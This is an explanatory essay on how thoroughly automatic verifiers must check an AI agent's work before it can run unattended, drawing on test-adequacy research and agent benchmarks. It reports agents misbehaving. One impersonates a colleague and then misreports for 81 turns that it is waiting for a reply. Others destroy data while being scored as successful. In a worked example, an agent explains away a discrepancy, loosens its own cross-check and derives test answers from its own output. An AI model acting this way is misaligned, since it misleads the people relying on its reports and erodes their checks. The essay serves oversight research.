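# How much of an agent's work must be checked before it can safely run unattended

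## What an unattended run is, and what a verifier can and cannot see

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or querying a database, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Agents now carry out jobs that take hundreds of rounds, and the people who start these jobs often do something else in the meantime. An unattended run is a stretch of an agent's work during which no person looks at or approves anything. Any checking during the run is automatic. A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects work. It can be a suite of software tests, a set of fixed rules, a proof checker, a second AI model acting as judge, or a mixture of these.

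A common-sense claim is that people can safely leave an agent unattended only while errors its verifier cannot detect remain unlikely. Every agent makes errors. The verifier catches those that affect what it checks, and the agent can try to fix them. The rest stay in the work, and a longer run creates more opportunities for them to occur. If this explanation is complete, longer runs require checking more of the work.

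Engineers of fault-tolerant computers used this idea before there were AI agents. They call the effectiveness of a protective technique its coverage. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) describe a lack of coverage as "a severe limitation" on how dependable a system can become. Whether lack of coverage is also the main limitation for an AI agent depends on what else goes wrong in a long run, and how often.

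### Steps and properties

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. A step is one unit of work after which a check could run. Steps have no natural size, so they can be counted in rounds of the loop, tool calls, words of output, minutes, or changes to outside systems, and the results can differ widely.

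Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, but the damage came from the only two changes it made to outside systems, the renamed account and the misdirected message. The number of steps in a run therefore means little without knowing what those steps were. A run can also be long because something is going wrong, since repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty.

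A property is one thing that must be true of the finished work or of how the agent did it. "The server is running" is a property of the result, while "the agent does not edit the user directory" is a property of how the agent worked. A verifier that inspects only the result will miss violations of the second kind. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Heydari and Liu, 2026) describes runs that graders scored as solved although the agent had deleted data or corrupted systems along the way.

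Some properties must be split into parts before they can be checked. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A line of code can check whether a disclosure was on time by comparing two timestamps. Whether a conflict was material is harder to reduce to code, so a developer would probably have a model judge it. Checking a single rule can therefore require both code that is nearly infallible and a model that is fallible.

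### A billing migration

Suppose an agent has to move an online shop's billing service to a new system. The job takes 200 steps. Each step is one change to code or data, after which the shop's test suite could run. The staff have listed 40 requirements, such as that refunds never exceed the payment, that each order produces exactly one charge, and that tax rounds to the cent on every invoice line as it did in the old service. The test suite checks some of the 40.

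At step 30 the agent writes the refund code. The code compares each refund with the original payment but ignores refunds the customer has already received. One test makes a $50 payment, refunds $30, and then requests another $30 refund, which the code should refuse. The code issues the second refund, so the test fails. At step 31, before anything else depends on the mistake, the agent adds earlier refunds to the comparison.

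At step 60 the agent writes the tax calculation so that it adds up the invoice first and rounds once at the end. Suppose an invoice has three items at $1.33 each, taxed at 5%. The old service rounded the tax on each line to 7 cents and charged 21 cents in all. The new one takes 5% of $3.99 and charges 20 cents. No test checks the rounding rule. The tests that cover invoices use prices such as $10 and $25, for which both methods give the same answer, so the whole suite passes.

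Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, in this case the agent's wrong assumption about when to round. An error is a wrong state that may lead to a failure, such as the tax function now in the code and every total it stores. A failure occurs when the service departs from what it should do, which happens here when a customer receives an invoice that is off by a cent. An error can exist for a long time without causing a failure, and many never cause one. This error would never cause one if the shop sold only items at round prices. Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error latent.

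A latent error does not stay where the agent put it, because later steps build on it.

- At step 85 the agent writes a monthly tax report that adds up the stored invoices. A test compares the report with the invoices and passes, since both contain the same mistake.
- At step 120 the agent recomputes a batch of old invoices as a cross-check, and some come out a cent different. The agent puts this down to noise in the old data and lets the comparison script ignore differences of up to two cents.
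- At step 150 it adds new tests and takes their expected values from the new service's own output. Anyone who now corrects the rounding will see tests fail.
- At step 190 the new service emails the month's invoices to customers.

The cross-check at step 120 produced the evidence that would have exposed the error, but the agent explained it away. The tolerance it added will also hide unrelated mistakes of a cent or two, so the error has weakened the checking for the rest of the run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns about this drift, in which small inaccuracies in an agent's working state compound into different behavior later. Wang and colleagues consider the central difficulty of verification to be that the check often relies on the same information as the work, as step 150 illustrates. The repair was one line at step 61, but by step 200 it involves the function, the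 report, the comparison script, the new tests and a letter to customers.

All of this can happen even with a careful test suite, because a suite only samples behavior. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that when agents write more code than any developer can review, oversight depends on the tests alone. It also notes that tests tend to exercise features one at a time, while users combine them. Billing software would have the same gap. The shop may well test discounts and refunds separately but not test refunding a discounted order.

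The rounding rule was at least on the list of 40 requirements. If the staff had forgotten to write it down, even a suite that checked every listed requirement could have missed it. Avižienis and colleagues call such an omission a specification fault, and note that people may recognize the resulting failure only from its consequences. Any figure for the share of requirements that a verifier checks depends on a list that may be incomplete.

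Verifiers also sometimes reject correct work. This mostly wastes time, but an agent may respond by trying to fix code that was already right.

### How long an agent can run, and how long anyone can leave it

Reports of agents working for days or months are now common, but they often aren't evidence about whether agents can safely run unattended.

The research organization METR expresses how hard a task an agent can do as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and METR (2026) repeats the warning in a separate note on the limits of the measure.

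Another is how long an agent keeps running. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) reports a deployment in which coding agents developed a first-person-shooter game over several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. This shows that the process can keep going and produce something playable, but not how many errors were in the game on the last day. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026), a machine starts an agent five times a day to work on eight code repositories, and Holloran reviews and merges the changes it proposes. For the accepted code, the unattended stretch ends at each review, so the five months are a series of short runs.

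Someone planning a run needs to know how long they can leave the agent alone at a risk they accept. For the same agent, this can differ widely from how long a task it can complete and how long it will keep working, and those two can also differ widely from each other. An agent might be capable of a migration that would take an engineer three weeks, keep working on it for two days, and still be safe to leave alone for only the first few dozen steps.

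Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, thinks the confusion explains most success stories. In what Gorman calls "silent failing", an agent makes an error that nobody notices and keeps going, while the error passes into dependent tasks and compounds. According to Gorman, there is no corroborated case of reliable long-horizon autonomy, and there may never be one with this kind of technology.

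This is the same mechanism as in the billing example, and we find it convincing for software with ordinary tests, but the general conclusion goes too far. Anthropic's 2026 account of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem describes agents that worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof passed Lean's checks, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem proved was the intended one. A researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, so the run was not strictly unattended, but the correctness of the proof did not depend on the researcher's attention. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Some lines from those attempts are still in the final proof, but they do no harm because Lean has checked them too.

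That run was close to the best case for automatic checking. Nearly all that mattered was whether the proof was valid and whether it proved the right statement, and a program could check both. A billing service, by contrast, may have 40 listed requirements and others that nobody remembered to list.

### What "safe" means, and what else could set the limit

No run, however short, is certain to be free of errors, so a run counts as safe if the chance that it leaves a surviving error is no higher than a limit set beforehand. A surviving error is one that remains in the work because the verifier missed it or its repair failed. The definition uses errors rather than failures because a failure may come months after the run, long after the decision about how long to leave the agent unattended.

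The figure should depend on how much harm the error would do. Avižienis and colleagues describe the usual practice of sorting failures into levels of severity and giving each level a maximum acceptable probability. The levels range from failures whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude larger. The shop might accept one chance in five that a run leaves a misaligned column in an internal report, and one in a thousand that it leaves a bug which charges customers twice. The rounding error falls between these, because it is trivial on each invoice but affects the tax the shop reports. Each class of error then sets its own limit on the length of a run, and the shortest limit applies.

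Besides verifier coverage, the length of a safe run could be limited by the agent's error rate, failed repairs of errors the verifier caught, or actions that nobody can undo. The binding limit is whichever of these four factors would lengthen the safe run most if it were improved while the others stayed the same. If the agent rarely errs, extra tests help little. If it errs often and the tests catch nearly everything, but every third repair breaks something else, the team should work on repair.

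*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) is the closest published work to the claim. Wang and Qi consider only platforms that revise their own agents, for example by rewriting an agent's instructions after reading records of its mistakes, and ask which revisions may go live without human sign-off. They require that someone has measured how well the verifier agrees with a trusted reference, and that the agreement clears a threshold based on how much harm approving a bad change would do. They also require that the platform has kept the old version, so that it can undo the change without new approval. Neither condition can make up for the other. Even a strong verifier makes some mistakes, and these may be permanent without the old version. With a weak verifier, the platform would keep approving and undoing bad changes.

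We think the rule is right about undoing, but somebody has to notice an error before anyone can undo it. The rule also applies to one change at a time and does not set a length of run. It leaves out how often the proposed changes are bad, so it gives the same result for a platform whose proposals are nearly always good as for one whose proposals are mostly harmful. For an agent on a long job, that frequency may well matter more than either condition.

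The binding limit can also change during a run. Until step 190 of the migration, the shop can restore any earlier version of the code and data, so a missed error means some rework once somebody finds it. A better test of the rounding rule is very valuable just before step 190, when the invoices go out, but afterwards the shop can only use it to work out how many customers to write to.

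## Measuring how much a verifier checks

A test suite that checks some of the shop's 40 requirements will catch some of the agent's errors. How long the agent can safely run depends on how many errors the suite catches, which nobody can count in advance because the agent has not made them yet. Software engineers have the same problem with human programmers, so they use measures of test adequacy, which are scores they can compute from a program and its tests alone. A high score guarantees much more on some measures than on others.

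### What it takes to catch a fault

Hossain and Dwyer (2022), in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*, set out four conditions that must all hold before a test catches a fault:

- Execution: the test runs the faulty code.
- Infection: running it puts a wrong value into the program's state.
- Propagation: the wrong value reaches an output.
- Detection: the test compares that output with the right answer and fails.

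The agent's tax calculation in the billing migration might look like this, with prices in cents:

```python
def invoice_tax(prices, rate, exempt):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    tax = round(total * rate)
    if exempt:
        tax = 0
    return tax
```

The faulty code rounds once per invoice instead of once per item, so the invoice with three items at $1.33 still comes to 20 cents instead of 21. A test with items at $10 and $25 runs the faulty code but gets the correct 175 cents. The test meets the execution condition but not the infection condition, so it passes.

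### The measures, from weakest to strongest

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Suppose the suite has one test, which calls the function for a tax-exempt customer buying the $10 and $25 items and ignores the result. Every statement runs, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach. The test makes the loop both continue and end, but it never tries a customer who isn't exempt, so it reaches three of the four outcomes. Adding a call for an ordinary customer brings branch coverage to 100%. The tests would still pass whatever number the function returned, because they never check the result.

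*Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) proposed a measure that takes this into account. The method starts from each assertion, the line of a test that compares a result with what it should be, and traces backwards through the run to find every statement that contributed to the result. Checked coverage is the share of statements found this way, which is 0% for the two calls above. Schuler and Zeller found a real test of this kind in Jaxen, a library for querying XML documents. It ran 83% of the statements in a parser but checked nothing the parser produced. Across seven open-source Java projects, statement coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage 43%. Part of that difference arose because the tracing tool lost track of values that passed through code written in other languages.

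The tax function's checked coverage rises from 0% to 100% with two assertions, that the ordinary customer pays 175 cents and that the exempt one pays nothing. But a wrong statement can contribute to a checked value without making any test fail. In the Jaxen parser, asserting only that the result was not null raised checked coverage to 65%, though a parser that returned a wrong but non-null result would still have passed.

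Mutation testing directly measures whether tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Six typical mutants of the tax function behave as follows when tested with its two assertions.

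| Change to the code | Tax for the ordinary customer | Tax for the exempt customer | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each price instead of adding it | −175 | 0 | Yes |
| Divide by the rate instead of multiplying | 70,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Reverse the exemption test | 0 | 175 | Yes |
| Set an exempt customer's tax to 1 | 175 | 1 | Yes |
| Start the total at 1 instead of 0 | 175 | 0 | No |
| Remove the rounding | 175 | 0 | No |

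The tests catch four of the six mutants, a score of 67%. Starting the total at 1 changes the unrounded tax to 175.05 cents, but rounding removes the difference before it reaches the output. One more test catches both surviving mutants. The tax on a single $1.49 item should be 7 cents, but the mutants return 8 and 7.45.

The mutation score and the statement, branch and checked coverage are now all 100%, but the function still breaks the rounding rule. The tests miss this because rounding per line and rounding once give the same answer on an invoice with one item. A killed mutant shows that the tests meet all four conditions for that fault, but the tool created its faults by changing single operations in code that was already wrong. None of those changes amounts to rounding in the wrong place.

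Engineers can instead build each mutant to violate one written requirement. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) does this because generic mutants cannot guarantee such a violation. The shop would change the old service's tax code to round once instead of on every line. All three tests would still pass, which shows that the suite does not check the rounding rule. A test invoice with three items at $1.33 each and an expected tax of 21 cents would check it. The method needs a program that already meets the requirement, which the shop has but a team building something new may not.

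| Measure | Execution | Infection | Propagation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or branch coverage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked coverage | Yes | No | A path to an assertion exists | The assertion may still pass |
| Killed generic mutant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one small change to the code |
| Killed requirement mutant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one violation of a listed requirement |

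### How much real test suites leave unchecked

The tax function is contrived, but the gap between running code and checking it is also large in real projects. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) measured this gap in eleven open-source Java libraries, using the developers' own tests. They took each decision outcome that the tests reached, forced the program to take the opposite one, and reran the tests. Forcing the change made at least one test fail for 80% of the 32,944 outcomes. For 18%, the program took a different path and every test still passed. The other 2% gave no clear result, mostly because the altered program never finished.

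Even among the 2,609 methods with perfect coverage, where the tests reached every outcome, a third had at least one outcome that could flip without a test failing. For example, one library has a function that describes a command-line option in words. The tests reached all eight of its outcomes, but seven could flip without a test failing because the assertions checked only that the text existed and how it began.

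The 18% somewhat overstates the problem. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of these outcomes closely and found that eight changed nothing that mattered and one was an artifact of the measurement. Eleven needed a different test input to be caught, and only two produced a visible difference that no assertion checked. So the usual weakness in this small sample is the same as in the tax function, where the assertions are fine but the test prices don't expose the error.

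The same experiment also tests the accuracy of checked coverage. In the six libraries where the tracing method worked well enough to compare, 19% of the outcomes it counted as checked could flip with every test still passing. The method also missed many outcomes that the tests caught, often because the program crashed or because the code ran inside the assertion.

Tests catch many faults simply because the program crashes. Schuler and Zeller deleted every assertion from the tests of the seven projects they studied, and the suites still caught 54% of the mutants they had caught before, mostly because the programs threw errors. A mutation score therefore combines faults that crash the program, which nearly any test would catch, with faults that don't. An invoice that is wrong by a cent doesn't cause a crash, so the overall score probably overstates how well the tests catch errors of that kind.

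### The dispute over coverage

Mutation testing is slow because it reruns tests for every mutant. Measuring coverage takes one run, and many teams set a target for it. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, asked whether suites with higher coverage catch more faults. They took five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and drew random suites from each program's existing tests, 1,000 of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), for 31,000 suites in all. For each suite they measured coverage and the share of mutants killed. They compared the two using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

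Across test suites of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants killed ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. But larger suites tend to run more code and kill more mutants. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was generally only moderate. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting how many mutants a suite killed. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target.

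Inozemtseva and Holmes also used a normalised score, which counts the mutants a suite killed as a share of those in the code it ran. Coverage generally had a low correlation with this score once suite size was fixed. Gopinath (2015), in *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?*, objected to the score itself. If tests killed every mutant in any code they ran, a suite that covers 10% of the program and one that covers 90% would both score 1, so coverage could not correlate with the score even though the second suite catches far more. Anyone interested in the total number of errors caught therefore has a good reason to ignore the normalised results. Gopinath also wrote, incorrectly, that the correlation dropped only for the normalised score. Inozemtseva and Holmes reported a smaller drop for the ordinary score too.

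The other objection is to holding test suite size fixed. Gopinath pointed out that nobody sets out to write exactly 100 tests, and that copying every test doubles a suite's size without improving it. Gopinath and Holmes later took up the question with six other researchers in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). The paper argues that developers write tests to exercise behavior, and that the number of tests follows from this. Coverage and size are so closely linked that holding one fixed weakens the apparent effect of the other, so a weaker correlation does not show that size was the real cause.

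Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests on 231 real faults from open-source Java programs. Suites built by picking tests one at a time and keeping each one that added coverage were more likely to expose the fault than random suites of the same size. Once no test could add more coverage, choosing tests that killed new mutants exposed more faults than continuing to choose by coverage or at random.

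Across projects, coverage also predicts the mutation score fairly well. In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) compared the two in over 200 Java projects and found a Kendall correlation of 0.82 for statement coverage, the highest of the measures they tried. They also report that coverage explains 94% of the variation, but they forced their fitted line through zero, which tends to inflate that figure.

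Coverage is still a reasonable guide to which test to write next, and low coverage reveals code whose faults the tests cannot catch. No result in the dispute lets us convert 90% coverage into a probability of catching an error. Two of the studies also exclude errors that no existing test catches, which matter most for an unattended run. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated any mutant that the full suite missed as harmless, which removed up to 35% of the mutants. Chen and colleagues used only faults that at least one existing test exposes. Both studies would have excluded the rounding error.

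Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested the mutation score as a substitute for coverage, but it can also mislead. Gopinath notes that some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and that many others are near-duplicates killed by the same tests. The unkillable mutants lower the score of a good suite, and the near-duplicates raise the score of a poor one. The list of surviving mutants is usually more informative than the score.

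### Someone has to know the right answer

None of the measures so far checks whether the expected values in the tests are correct. The new test of the tax function needs the number 21, which has to come from the old service, the tax rules or an accountant. Testers call whatever distinguishes right output from wrong an oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. *State Field Coverage* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of oracle failure, false alarms on correct behavior and missed faults.

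Some tests don't need the exact answer. The rule that refunds never exceed the payment applies to every order, so a program can generate thousands of orders and check the rule on each. Rules like this are easy to apply widely but often weak. For example, a rule that tax is never negative accepts both 20 cents and 21 cents, even when only one is correct.

At step 150 of the migration, the agent took its expected values from the new service's own output, so the tests recorded 20 cents as correct. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) studies a worse version, in which the test recomputes the expected value on each run by calling the code it is testing. A recorded value at least makes the test fail if somebody later changes the tax calculation, whereas a recomputed value changes along with the result, so the test still passes.

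Canedo's example comes from an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft waiting to land flies a racetrack pattern whose width is twice its turning radius. A test compared the width of the simulated pattern with the expected width and allowed a difference of 6%. Canedo introduced a fault that made the aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230, which shrank the pattern by 24%. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning-radius function, using the same wrong speed.

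Canedo then took the expected values from published flight procedures instead. With no new assertions, the tests for that part of the simulator killed 21 of 46 mutants (46%), up from 12 (26%). When Canedo did the reverse in another part, making a sound test depend on the code it judged, the tests stopped killing 4 of the 19 mutants there. The study covers one system by one developer, and most of the surviving mutants had other causes, such as functions that the tests never called. Canedo also points out that a test whose expected values come from the code it judges gets a perfect checked coverage score, because the function under test contributes to both sides of the comparison.

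A check can also pass because it never ran, or because the data it needed was missing. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed on the basis of checks it never ran, and a data-quality score that counts the filled-in values in a column. If an earlier step deletes the problem rows, the column scores as complete. An agent that drops the invoices it cannot convert would pass such a check.

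### From property coverage to detection rate

Suppose the shop's staff use requirement mutants to go through their list and find that the suite checks 36 of the 40 requirements. Property coverage, the share of the listed properties that the verifier checks, is 90%. The length of a safe run depends on a different number, the detection rate, which is the probability that the verifier catches an error the agent makes. If each error breaks one property, the detection rate is

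c = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₄₀d₄₀

where w is the share of the agent's errors that break a given property and d is the probability that the verifier catches such an error. Property coverage gives all 40 properties equal weight and treats every check as perfect.

The difference can be large. The table follows 100 errors through the same suite under three assumptions about where they fall.

| Where the errors fall | Errors in the 36 checked properties | Errors in the 4 unchecked properties | Caught if the checks are perfect | Caught if each check works 80% of the time |
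|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 40 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 72 |
| Half in the unchecked four | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Nearly all in the checked 36 | 98 | 2 | 98 | 78 |

With 90% property coverage, the suite might catch between 40% and 98% of the errors. In the middle row, adding a test for one of the four unchecked requirements would catch about 12 more errors in every 100, while perfecting the 36 existing checks would catch 10 more.

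Errors tend to cluster, and so do gaps in checking. Inozemtseva and Holmes note that most faults in object-oriented programs are usually in a few components. Rahman and colleagues studied eleven libraries and counted the unchecked outcomes, meaning those that could flip without a test failing. In seven of the libraries, five or fewer classes (the units into which Java code is divided) held half of these outcomes. They also planted other kinds of fault and recorded where these went undetected. In the HTML library jsoup, at least one planted fault went undetected at 79% of the places controlled by an unchecked outcome, compared with 32% of those controlled by a checked one.

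Agents seem likely to make more errors where checks are missing, although these findings do not show it. A rule that is hard to state precisely is hard to test and to implement. "Each order produces exactly one charge" is easy to test and hard to get wrong by accident. The rounding rule, however, depends on a behavior of the old service that both the person writing the tests and the agent may have missed. Errors can also be concentrated where checks exist, as when most of them are crashes and broken interfaces that any test would catch.

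The mutation score may not reflect how many of an agent's errors the test suite catches, because the tool places mutants wherever it finds an operation to change, and agents may err elsewhere. Staff can get a better estimate by collecting errors that reviewers or customers found in the agent's earlier work, putting each one back into the code, and running the suite without any test written in response to it. If the suite catches 18 of 30, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%. The true rate is probably lower, because the sample contains only errors that somebody found. Chen and colleagues observe that the number of unfound faults in a program is unknowable.

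### Requirements nobody listed

If the staff left ten requirements off their list, the suite actually checks 36 of 50, or 72%, but they can't calculate this. A similar omission affected Canedo's simulator before the study began. An aircraft flew a perfectly shaped waiting pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. Every test passed because the tests checked the order of the turns and straight legs but not the aircraft's position.

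Written documentation may not help much. Egashira and colleagues inspected the developers' documentation for a sample of open-source programs and found it too incomplete to write tests from, so they had to work out the requirements from existing tests and the programs' behavior.

Forgotten requirements are especially hard to find when the agent has written no code for them. Suppose the old service never charged a card less than 50 cents, and nobody wrote this down. If the new service lacks this rule, it has no code for the rule that a test could run or a mutation tool could alter, so every score in this section could be 100% despite the omission.

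Two people can roughly estimate how many requirements are missing by writing the list separately. If one writes 30 requirements, the other writes 28, and 24 are the same, they have 34 different requirements between them. The standard estimate of the full number, borrowed from counting wild animals, is 30 × 28 / 24 = 35, which suggests that about one is missing from both lists. This assumes that the two people forget things independently, but colleagues tend to overlook the same things, so the real number is likely to be higher.

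For a migration, the staff can check the work without a list by running the old and new services on a month of real orders and looking at every difference. This would expose the 50-cent rule as well as the rounding. The agent's cross-check at step 120 was of this kind, and it found the one-cent differences. An agent building something new has no old service to compare with, so its verifier can check only what somebody thought to ask for.

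## How much the verifiers used with agents miss

An agent that builds something new usually writes its own tests, which then check the rest of its run. An established project already has some tests written by its developers. In studies of both kinds, the share of errors caught ranges from under 20% to nearly 90%. Much of that spread arises because the studies define errors differently.

### Tests an agent writes from a specification

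TestSuiteBench, which Egashira and colleagues published in October 2026, asks an agent to write a complete test suite for a program from its written specification, without ever seeing the program. The benchmark covers 165 open-source command-line applications, such as text processors and build tools. A typical specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections. Each application also has a working reference program, a reference test suite (typically 679 tests) and an average of 74 mutants.

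A mutant that crashed on startup would fail every test, so catching it would reveal nothing about which requirements a suite checks. Egashira and colleagues therefore tried to make each mutant break one requirement and leave everything else intact:

- For each section of the specification they picked six reference tests. A coding agent changed the reference program so that one of these tests failed, and repeated this for each of the six.
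- They ran the whole reference suite on the six mutants and kept the three that best isolated the intended fault.
- A coding agent revised those three to remove unrelated failures.
- They discarded any mutant that its intended test missed, or that more than 20% of the other tests caught.

After this process, 73% of the mutants each failed exactly one reference test, up from 32%. The coding agent was also told to change the program's logic rather than its response to one particular input. For example, in a tool that manages host names, an early mutant failed only when the user added three domains with the exact names used in the test. The improved mutant kept only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

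Egashira and colleagues counted only tests that the reference program passes, because a suite that failed every program would otherwise get a perfect score. They also had each model write the program from the same specification and ran the reference tests on the result.

| Model | Mutants its tests catch | Its tests that pass on the reference program | Reference tests its own programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
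| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Agents seem to fail mostly at choosing what to test. The best models understand the specifications, because the programs they write pass over 90% of the reference tests, yet their own tests miss about half the mutants. When GPT-5.6 Sol could run the reference program while writing its tests, and so look up the correct output for any input, the share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Egashira and colleagues tried this with only one model.

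Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and Opus about 9% fewer. Scores also fell as specifications got longer, clearly for Sol (a correlation of −0.42 with the number of sections) and only slightly for Opus (−0.16). Sol caught 31% of mutants at its lowest reasoning setting and 47% at its highest, for about five times the cost. Combining the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini helped less, catching 59% of the mutants, against 54% for Opus alone in the same count.

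### Whether an agent's own errors are as hard to catch

The 55.5% detection rate is for planted faults. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their mutants may not resemble the faults that occur in practice, and there are reasons to think the rate for real faults could be either higher or lower.

An agent's own errors may be harder for it to catch, because it will probably overlook the same rules in the tests that it overlooked in the code. TestSuiteBench cannot measure this, because its faults did not come from the agent under test. The benchmark's specifications are also much more complete than most teams would have. On 30 applications with substantial developer documentation, Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the benchmark's specification and 4.0% from the documentation.

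Many real errors, however, do more damage than these mutants. If an agent leaves out a whole command or breaks the code that reads the input file, its program will fail many tests at once, and the selection process removed mutants of that kind. The benchmark is therefore most informative about narrow errors, such as the one-cent rounding mistake, and probably overstates the share of all errors that verifiers miss.

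### Tests that cannot fail when they should

In one TestSuiteBench application, a code-search tool has to accept several files at once, and a mutant ignores every file after the first. Sol's tests passed because they never searched more than one file at a time. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands.

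*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 tasks in which an agent must add tests to a real project. To check these tests, the benchmark runs them twice. They should pass on the working code and fail when the relevant code is replaced by a stub that does nothing.

One task concerned a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that processes incoming email according to the user's rules. The stub replaced the function with a line that returned zero. GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox in which the user had already read every message, so there was nothing to process. Its test checked that the function returned zero, that a counter of calls stayed at zero, and that both messages were still in the mailbox. A function that does nothing also meets these conditions, so the test passed with the stub in place. The reference solution tested cases in which the function has to act. For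 example, a rule that deletes messages should reduce the mailbox from three messages to one, but the stub leaves all three.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents often write many tests with weak assertions. Agents test what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding tool, passed 44% of the test-writing tasks. A pass also required the tests to cover everything on an expert's list, so 44% is not a detection rate.

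### Tests against agents' real mistakes

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by agents instead of planted faults. They collected 82,579 patches, or proposed code changes, that coding agents had written for 619 software issues, and labeled each patch correct or incorrect by running the project's official tests. They then had other agents write tests for each issue and measured how well those tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones.

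The tests from GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches, the highest share of any configuration and far more than Sol's 37.7% on TestSuiteBench. But they accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches, about 36% of the patches they rejected would be correct. A suite that rejected everything would catch every error, so a detection rate means little without the false rejection rate, the share of correct work that the check rejects.

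Other configurations made a different trade-off. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rejected 74% of the incorrect patches and accepted 76% of the correct ones. No configuration did well on both counts for many issues. The best was Sol, whose tests reproduced the issue and classified every patch correctly on 9.2% of the tasks.

One of the issues concerned Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when a user gave it several default addresses. Sol's test required an error message when the list of addresses was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch labeled correct. It also accepted a patch labeled incorrect because it did not check the order of the addresses, although the official tests do. The issue did not mention the order, however. Lu and colleagues' labels are therefore only as good as the official tests, which also have gaps.

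### Tests that developers wrote

Most of what researchers know about those gaps comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and submits a patch. The grader then runs tests that the developers wrote when they fixed the issue, which the agent never sees. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that experienced engineers screened for quality.

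Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for wrong patches that the grader had accepted. They used a model to write additional tests and reviewed by hand every case where an agent's patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The developers' test used data with values missing from both columns, and an accepted patch crashed when values were missing from only one.

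The extra tests exposed weak test suites in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 584 patches accepted on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, another subset, 170 of the 599 patches accepted on 23 tasks (28.4%) were wrong. Some wrong patches passed because the grader's script for reading test logs misread results that ran over more than one line. In Verified, the script had recorded 79 wrong patches as passing.

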